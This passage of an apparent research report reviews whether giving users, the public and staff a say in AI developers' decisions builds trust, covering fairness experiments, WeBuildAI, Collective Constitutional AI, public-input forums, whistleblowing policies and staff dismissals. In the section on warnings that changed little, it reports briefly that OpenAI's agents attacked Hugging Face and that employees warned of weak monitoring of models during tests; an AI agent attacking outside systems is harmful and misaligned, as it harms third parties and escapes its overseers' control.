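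People can also have some control after a decision by challenging it. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) reports that being able to contest an algorithm's decision made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved how fair the process seemed in terms of the quality of information people received. Human oversight of the algorithm had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. A developer that cuts off a user's access for suspected misuse might therefore gain more from offering a working appeal than from announcing that a person reviews its software's decisions. However, this study, too, measured fairness rather than trust.

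Related research examines algorithm aversion, people's tendency to trust a human over an algorithm that predicts more accurately, often because they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied what happens when people can adjust an imperfect algorithm. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) cites research of this kind as evidence that people become less averse to an algorithm when they contribute to changing it. Less aversion does not necessarily mean more trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, because someone who can correct an algorithm is less vulnerable to its errors and could rely on it more without trusting it more.

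### Building the algorithm together

*WeBuildAI*, published in 2019, describes the project that came closest to sharing a real organisation's decisions. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to charities. Its dispatchers chose a charity for each donation by hand, sometimes more than a hundred times a day, and tended to choose the same ones. A fifth of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but staff were unsure how to weigh a charity's need against the distance a volunteer would have to drive.

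The researchers asked donors, charities, volunteers and staff to settle this. Twenty-three people took part, 15 of whom finished all the individual sessions. Each of them worked on a small model of their own priorities, in one or both of two ways:

- They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, size and other factors, and a machine-learning program inferred how much weight they gave to each factor.
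- They set scores for the factors directly.

Participants who had built both kinds of model chose the one that represented them better. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible charities, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three charities, a person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none, and the charity with the most points ranks first. The weights given to the four stakeholder groups also affect the total. A dispatcher sees the top recommendations and makes the final decision.

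On Arnstein's ladder this is well above consultation, because participants' priorities went directly into the algorithm, but it is not full control, because the dispatcher can ignore the recommendation. Almost all the participants liked the dispatcher having that power, because a dispatcher might know things that the algorithm did not. Their approval seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment that found no effect of human oversight. Perhaps oversight matters more to people who know the overseers, or perhaps people praise it in interviews but give it little weight when they judge a decision.

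In interviews, the participants said that the organisation's openness and its inclusion of several groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the organisation. Eight became more sympathetic towards the organisation, four of them because they now understood how hard the choices were. One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such a complex task, came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how his models worked. These reactions fit several mechanisms that could connect participation with trust, including control, respect and direct checking.

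Another volunteer, by contrast, came to trust the organisation less. The researchers showed participants the average models of the other groups, and she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She concluded that the staff held different principles from hers, though she still trusted the shared algorithm and thought it was fair. Her case shows that participation can reduce trust in a system's owner without reducing trust in the system. An AI developer that let outsiders into its discussions of acceptable risk might lose some of their trust in the same way, if they discovered that its managers would accept dangers that they would not.

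The project is weak evidence that participation causes trust. It had no comparison group, no trust scale and no survey from before the work began. Participants had volunteered, and most already had a connection with the charity. They described their feelings to the team that had designed the process, and at least one participant said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers. The organisation had not started using the algorithm, so nobody had yet lost out under it.

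The project provides more evidence about trustworthiness than most studies do, because the researchers also checked how well the algorithm performed. They ran it on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The algorithm reduced inequality from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every charity receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one charity receives them all. It also sent more food to poorer areas and slightly shortened the median trip, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, learned that the volunteers' models were much more varied.

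These improvements might have come from automation more than from participation. The researchers compared their algorithm with human dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm that the staff or the developers had designed alone. Such an algorithm might have spread donations just as evenly. Participants would then be right to trust the new system more because it performed better, but not because they helped build it.

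### When the decision goes against you

People who get what they want tend to think well of how they got it. Wang and colleagues measured this in a randomised experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. The researchers varied three things:

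- whether the worker passed or failed;
- whether the algorithm's error rates were similar across demographic groups or much higher for some of them;
- how the developers had built the algorithm, including whether they had outsourced the work and how open they were about the process.

Workers then rated the algorithm's fairness, and learned at the end that the scenario was hypothetical and the results random. They rated the algorithm as fairer if they had passed and if it was unbiased, but passing had the larger effect. People with more education were less influenced by their own result. Bias lowered the ratings more when the description of the algorithm's development mentioned outsourcing or disclosed more about the process.

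The workers took no part in developing the algorithm, so the experiment cannot show whether participation would have softened the effect of a bad result. It is more relevant to people who, like most users, hear about a developer's process from outside. Openness may make bad news more damaging among these people, because a description that shows how a system became biased gives them more reason to blame its developers.

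A good process can increase trust even when the outcome is unfavourable. Everyone in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues lost, but people who saw others' views trusted the process more than people who did not. Because nobody won, the experiment cannot show how much losing reduced trust. Winners might have trusted the process far more, and seeing others' views might have made more or less difference to them. In the follow-up interviews, one participant admitted to feeling heard only when a decision went their way.

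An unfavourable outcome may damage people's view of an organisation less than their view of the decision itself. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which favourable outcomes explained 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task, but 7% of the variation in their commitment to an organisation. Commitment is different from trust, but if both respond to outcomes in the same way, an unpopular release decision might leave most of people's trust in a developer intact.

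In safety decisions, this bias is a particular problem for careful developers. If a developer consults its users and then delays a model, they notice the delay at once but can't see any harm it prevents. If the developer instead releases the model early, users get what they wanted and may not learn of the risks for months. Users who judge the process by its result could therefore rate the hasty developer's consultation as fairer.

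### How the studies compare

The researchers measured different things, so their results can be set side by side but cannot be used to rank voice, information and control by their effect on trust.

| Study | What people could do or see | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulay and colleagues | Give an interview | Trust in the process | No significant effect |
| Fulay and colleagues | See others' views and experiences | Trust in the process | Higher, at least among people who gave no interview |
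| *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* | Change the result as a group | Perceived fairness | Higher |
| *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* | Contest the decision | Perceived procedural fairness | Higher |
| *WeBuildAI* | Help to build the algorithm | Interview comments on fairness and trust | Mostly higher, with no comparison group |
| Wang and colleagues | Read about the algorithm and their own result | Perceived fairness | Higher for people who passed |

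Voice alone has the weakest support. The one experiment that isolated it found that people felt heard but did not clearly trust the process more, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Control looks more promising, although there is much better evidence that it improves perceived fairness than that it improves trust. In both studies that gave people substantial control, it came with discussion, learning or a result they liked better. No study gave some people voice and others control over the same decision, then varied whether people in each group got the outcome they wanted.

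A developer could run that experiment before a real decision about a new safeguard by randomly assigning willing users to three groups: one that hears only the result, one that comments, and one that elects representatives with a binding vote. It could repeat the trial for several safeguards, so that each group sometimes got the decision it wanted and sometimes did not. An independent team would need to run the surveys and ask separately about the decision, the process, the model and the company. It would also need to survey some users who had only read about the vote, as most of the developer's users would have.

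## Do users and the public trust a developer more when it asks for their input?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI models should behave. The organisers wanted to learn what people expect of AI, and their published accounts mainly show how much influence participants had. They don't report whether participants came to trust the developer more, which would probably have been the best evidence on this question because real developers ran the exercises. Evidence on trust has to come from other sources, mostly research on governments.

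### Writing the rules for a chatbot

The public had the most direct influence in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to choose between possible responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the project trained a model on a list written by the public instead of Anthropic's.

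The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, unclear or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model that ability.

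To choose among the rest, the researchers first sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. Then 77% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups. The researchers chose this cut-off so the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

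About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and it was about as good as the other model at language and mathematics. It was also more likely to decline to give political opinions.

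For the experimental model, the public's role was well above consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because people's statements went into training with only light editing. The public had much less influence over the models Anthropic sells. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic reported adding one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

If people trust decisions more when they have some control over them, the participants had more reason than most people to trust Anthropic's decisions. But Huang and colleagues evaluated the models rather than people's opinions of the company, and they left the effects of taking part to future research. They also acknowledged that their method does not cover decisions about a developer's organisation or governance, and nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a model or what risks would justify a delay.

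OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), two of the ten winning teams found that taking part in a deliberation made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

This effect is on trust in other citizens rather than in OpenAI. It might reduce people's willingness to leave decisions to OpenAI, since someone who thinks the public is capable of guiding AI has less reason to accept a company doing it alone. Some teams found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, so any gain in trust among them might not appear in the wider public. The grants did not directly change a model, but OpenAI set up a team to build a system for using public input.

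In 2025, OpenAI asked for input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

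People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. This could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

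Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. The company was less willing to change the document's higher-level rules, which take precedence over users' instructions. It did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant. This is consultation, although OpenAI was more open than most organisations about what it did with the answers.

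Both companies focused on views that most participants shared. This makes a large group less likely to feel overruled, but it also avoids the cases that would test trust most. Someone who agrees with 80% of a company's rules may still distrust it because of the other 20%, and someone who likes every rule may doubt that the company will follow them.

### Forums on chatbots and agents

Meta's Community Forums give people more opportunity to discuss the issues. They use Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) covers a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks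 on a user's behalf, and had 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for another forum on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

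The companies' use of this advice is difficult to trace. Meta reports that it shares forum results with teams across the company to inform product and policy decisions, and notes that the forums often deal with long-term questions. But its summary of the November forum, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, lists what participants wanted without naming a product or policy that changed as a result, so participants would learn little from it about whether their views had mattered.

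James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, said that the 2025 forum was "building trust". The published findings, however, are mostly about what would make people comfortable with agents, not whether they trust Meta or Microsoft. Even willingness to use an agent is weak evidence of trust if the user has to approve each action. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about trust in agents in a linked survey, described in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

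Measuring trust in the companies would be easy because a deliberative poll already surveys people before and after they deliberate. The organisers could add a question about trust in each sponsor and put the same questions to a similar group that did not deliberate. Without that group, a change in trust might reflect that month's news.

The exercises compare as follows. "Not reported" in the last column means that the organisers' accounts discussed here give no before-and-after result.

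| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | What changed | Trust in the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | The principles of an experimental model | The experimental model's behaviour; one principle in Claude's constitution | Not reported |
| Democratic Inputs grants | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Prototypes for gathering public input | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work | Not reported |
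| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Proposals to change the Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some proposals | Not reported |
| Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums | 1,545 people in four countries, then 887 in five | Advice on chatbots and agents | Meta describes only a general influence on its decisions | Not reported |
| 2025 multi-company forum | 503 people in the United States and India | Advice to six companies on agents | Meta names no specific change | Not reported |

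### What happened inside the companies

Most of these exercises began after a study found little public participation in commercial AI. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine from companies that develop AI and three outside experts. The interviewees generally approved of participation, and building trust was one of the purposes they discussed, but most could say little about what their own organisations were doing. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually experts rather than members of the public, about a product's design or usability. *Going public* concluded that participation was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions.

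The interviewees said that participation took time and money, and that it was often unclear whose job it was. Staff had to justify it to colleagues in terms of revenue, and one interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies had little reason to be open about their methods, they said, because publishing them might give away intellectual property or attract bad press. It was hard to ask useful questions about a general-purpose model because nobody knew how people would use it.

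The sample was small, and people may have known of projects they couldn't discuss. But many interviewees were already interested in participation, so they were more likely than their colleagues to have heard of any projects. The finding that there were few projects is therefore more credible than the sample size suggests.

Companies now publish more. Collective Constitutional AI released its anonymised data and code, OpenAI released the data from its 2025 study, and Meta has supported public reports on its forums. Writing for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) explained in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company shares the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Participants in OpenAI's study judged specific responses, which partly solves the problem of asking people about a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Our approach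 to the Model Spec* still lists this work among the company's ways of gathering public feedback.

In every public input exercise, the company chose the subject and decided how far to apply the result to its products. No company used an exercise to ask the public to approve or block a release. Participants might still have felt respected, but they had little control over the products.

### People who only hear about it

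Only a few thousand people have taken part in these exercises, so any large effect on public trust would have to occur among people who heard about them without taking part.

Political scientists have studied a similar question using mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate and make recommendations. The researchers describe a political decision to people who had no part in it, and vary whether the description includes a mini-public. Germann, Marien and Muradova found in *Scaling Up?* that involving a mini-public could make the wider public see a decision as more legitimate.

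The effect of asking for input seems to depend on whether the government acts on it. In an online survey experiment in Belgium, Van Dijk and Lefevere (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*) found that people tended to support the political system more when the government fully adopted a mini-public's recommendations than when representatives decided without one. When the government did not adopt the recommendations, support was lower than if there had been no mini-public.

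This is the most relevant evidence for a developer considering a citizens' panel, because it compares asking for advice and then ignoring it with not asking at all. A developer may gain trust if it follows the panel's advice, but one that isn't prepared to take the advice may end up less trusted than if it hadn't asked. OpenAI's 2025 exercise falls between following advice and ignoring it, because OpenAI accepted some proposals and not others.

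The result may not carry over to companies. The Belgian study measured political support, which is broader than trust in a particular decision-maker. Citizens also have a recognised right to a say in government, but may not expect one from a company. They might therefore resent a company less than a government for ignoring them, or be more suspicious of its motives for asking.

People in these experiments also had to read about the mini-public, whereas most of a chatbot's users have probably never heard of the exercises described above. If learning about a panel raised trust by five percentage points, and 2% of users learned about it, average trust among all users would rise by 0.1 points. The developer could advertise the panel more widely, but this would make the panel look more like participation-washing.

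### When governments ask about AI

Governments have consulted the public on AI by inviting written comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three of these consultations and examined who responded, what help they received, and whether officials used their comments.

In Australia, a consultation on responsible AI lasted about two months and drew 510 submissions. Officials also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. In the United States, an agency asked for comments on models whose parameters anyone can download. It posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and received 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals. In Colombia, 73 people responded to a draft plan for ethical AI, and more than half came from universities. They had just over a week to comment, and the government published the final plan six days after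 the deadline.

Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments had informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been truly responsive. Colombia's ministry told them it had carefully analysed the comments and used relevant ones, but they found the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not show what had changed. The American agency mentioned the consultation in its report but did not explain how the comments had affected the report.

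Their verdict on Australia is harder to accept in full. The government published a response that linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards. This went beyond acknowledging those concerns, even if it fell short of what many people had asked for. Someone who saw their own suggestion in the response might reasonably have felt that the government had listened.

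The researchers believe that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust. This is their judgement, as they did not survey anyone, but it fits a finding they cite from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. On average across its members, only 32% of people thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. If users are as sceptical of companies, most would not expect a developer to act on their input. A visible change might then impress them more because it was unexpected, but the developer would have to convince them that their input had caused it.

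An open invitation also seems likely to draw only a small, self-selected group. Even Australia, the most active of the three, heard from a tiny fraction of its population, and the researchers think a recent scandal over automated welfare debts may have encouraged people to take part. The developers avoided some of this self-selection by recruiting participants, but their samples were still small, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English.

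### Wanting oversight and trusting more

Surveys show that people want more control over AI than companies alone would provide, but that doesn't mean they would trust a company more if it gave them some. The most detailed recent evidence on oversight is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), based on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or technology companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

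Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large. Respondents favored government control in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred company control. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government and company control.

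Trust in technology companies was not significantly associated with support for regulating AI after the researchers accounted for other differences between people. A developer therefore can't infer from the demand for oversight that people distrust it, or that meeting the demand would win their trust.

Preferences and trust also diverged in an earlier survey, a 2023 poll of 24,000 people in 21 countries cited by Aaronson and Moreno. Respondents preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, yet only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Perhaps people thought the companies had the necessary knowledge but doubted they would use it in the public interest. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they would then be crediting the companies with ability but not with benevolence or integrity.

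Neither survey included a question about taking part in decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between governments and companies, and those who preferred government control may have wanted someone competent to handle the matter so that they wouldn't have to. Wanting a regulator, wanting a citizens' panel and wanting a personal say are different preferences. To find out whether satisfying any of them would affect trust, researchers would have to compare people who got what they wanted with people who did not.

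Wildemann and Ambach (2026) made a small-scale comparison of this kind in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, an experiment on control over personal data. They had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming referendums, then asked them to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some participants could only accept or decline, while others could also set limits on how the researchers would use their data. Donating is closer to an act of trust than answering a survey is, because donors hand over something sensitive and rely on others to treat it properly.

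People who could set limits felt more in control, and many used the settings to restrict what happened to their data. But they were no more likely to donate. Of all participants, 91.7% agreed to donate, so only about 17 refused, too few to show what might have changed their minds. The project was also non-commercial and took place in a country where trust in institutions is high. A company that starts with less trust has more room to gain it, so the same choice might make more difference to its users.

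## Do staff trust safety decisions more when they have a say?

Staff know far more than users do about how a developer makes its safety decisions. They work with the managers, may see the test results, and remember what happened to colleagues who objected. But most research on whether having a say at work builds trust looks at issues such as pay, appraisals and workloads rather than dangerous technology.

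### Evidence from other workplaces

Employees who consider procedures fair usually trust their managers more. Dirks and Ferrin (2002), in *Trust in Leadership*, pooled four decades of research and found a correlation of 0.61 between perceived procedural justice and trust in leaders. For participative decision-making, in which managers involve employees in decisions, the correlation with trust was 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that trust shares about 37% of its variation with perceived fairness and about 21% with participation.

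These associations are strong, but the way researchers collect the data probably inflates them. The same employee often answers both sets of questions in one sitting, so someone who is annoyed with the boss that week will give low marks on both.

Trust can also lead staff to speak up, rather than the other way round. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) found that staff of a restaurant chain spoke up more when their managers seemed open to it, partly because they felt safe. In a workplace like that, the people who speak up will tend to be the ones who already trust their managers, even if speaking up has no effect on trust. A general tendency to trust people is less likely to explain the link between speaking up and trust, since its correlation with trust in leaders was only about 0.16 in Dirks and Ferrin's data.

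An experiment can rule out this reverse effect. In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995), members of management teams trusted their leader more if the leader showed consideration for their input. Mayer and Davis's study of a new appraisal system supports the same conclusion. Some of the association is therefore probably causal, but we can't tell how much from these studies.

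There is less evidence on workers' participation in introducing AI. For *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), Lane, Williams and Broecke surveyed more than 5,000 workers in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. That may be because consultation led to better systems, or because employers who consult their staff also train them better. This result does not show whether workers trusted the managers who chose the AI.

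Safety decisions differ from all of these because an employee who objects to a risky release is mostly worried about other people, while one who disputes an appraisal is defending her own interests. A fair hearing may therefore do less to console an employee who loses an argument over a release.

### What staff at AI developers can do

*Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out unusually detailed rules on how OpenAI staff can object. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies, from "AI safety concerns", which include gaps in testing and weak safeguards. Staff should normally raise safety concerns in everyday discussion. If that doesn't work, or they feel uncomfortable doing it, they can go to the Compliance team or use a hotline, anonymously if they wish. Compliance consults subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already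 dealing with the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This gives staff a voice. The review is meant to check that the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not consider it a formal investigation. An employee who thinks well-informed managers made a reckless choice could get a prompt, courteous review that changes nothing. In the same policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was based on good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. In effect, this asks them to accept decisions on grounds of procedural justice.

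Decision control sits higher up. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees them. The main channels at a developer organised like this compare as follows:

| Channel | What an employee can do | Voice or decision control? |
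|---|---|---|
| Everyday discussion | Argue against a decision before or after managers make it | Voice |
| Compliance team or hotline | Ask for a review of how managers made the decision | Voice |
| Internal safety committee | Advise senior leaders, if a member | Voice, with more influence than most staff have |
| Board committee | Hope that someone passes the concern on | Voice for staff; control for the directors |
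| Report to a public authority | Give evidence to an official who may have power over the company | Voice |
| Threat to resign | Put pressure on managers | No formal control, but sometimes real power |

The last row matters because AI researchers are hard to replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that staff objections work partly because companies fear losing people they need. The clearest example, which did not involve a safety decision, is Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board dismissed him in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him.

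Developers differ in the formal channels they offer staff for reporting concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about these channels. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to a public authority, while another also listed its board, a compliance or risk officer, its lawyers and an independent third party. These are the companies' own answers, and staff may see the channels differently. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for developers to publish their policies, draws on interviews with a non-representative sample of insiders, many of whom did not know about, understand or trust their employer's internal channels.

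The campaign comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff who raise concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

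AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy has no appeal procedure for staff who disagree with the result of a review, and no commitment to report on how the system performs. Staff may therefore have no way to find out how often a concern has changed a decision. If people trust decisions because they expect to influence them, this is a serious omission. A developer could easily fix it by telling staff each quarter how many concerns it received and what it changed in response.

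### Protection for people who report

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, but a developer can take a serious risk without breaking the law. Some laws also require a particular kind of report. AIWI points to a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the financial regulator. An employee who trusts her managers enough to approach them first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the authorities.

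AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones. Most employees try internal channels first, so internal whistleblowers would make up most cases even if the two kinds of report were equally risky.

California now has a law specifically for developers of the most powerful models. It requires protection from retaliation, an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the person who made the report, and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. AIWI judged that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but did not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. OpenAI may still provide them in practice.

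A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

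These laws would probably lead staff to report more, but that would not necessarily mean they trusted their employer more. The extra reports might come from employees who still distrust their managers but fear them less.

### The 2024 departures and the "Right to Warn"

By May 2024, the publication Transformer had counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. Others resigned, and two of those described losing trust. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control highly capable AI, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability.

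Leike had more say in safety matters than almost anyone else at OpenAI, and he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. His case suggests that having a say does not preserve trust when the person is repeatedly overruled or thinks the company has broken a promise. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, he doubted OpenAI's integrity more than its ability.

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that existing law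 did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A month later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* described a complaint to the financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal authorities.

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns that October, so public pressure may have improved the channels. Staff still may not have come to trust them, because someone who credits the improvement to bad publicity might conclude that going to the press works better than going to Compliance.

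### A letter signed by more than a thousand staff

In the much larger "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, staff from several leading developers called for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. More than a thousand had signed it, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report on KJZZ. In a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

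The letter is good evidence that concern about the speed of development extended well beyond a few dissidents, but it is weaker evidence about trust. Wang described it as a request for the US government to set the pace, which someone might sign because she distrusts her managers, or because she trusts them but thinks competition leaves them little choice. By September, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had endorsed the idea of pacing themselves. The views of the roughly 90% who did not sign are even harder to infer. Some may have disagreed, and others may have agreed but feared for their careers or never seen the letter.

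### Warnings that changed little

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter by members of Congress who cite The New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

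Other employees had warned about weak internal security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which summarizes NDTV's reporting, says some of them came to believe that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about protecting the company's technology. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage and has strengthened its protections.

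The security warnings are consistent with the frustration effect, which occurs when people can speak but have no influence. However, the reporting relies on five anonymous sources, and journalists rarely hear from employees whose concerns a manager resolved. The employees may also have distrusted management before they spoke up.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worried that new model designs would make it harder to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

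The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. In September, a news site published details of how OpenAI's latest model worked, and the company began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

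The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his safety concerns. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company long before to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

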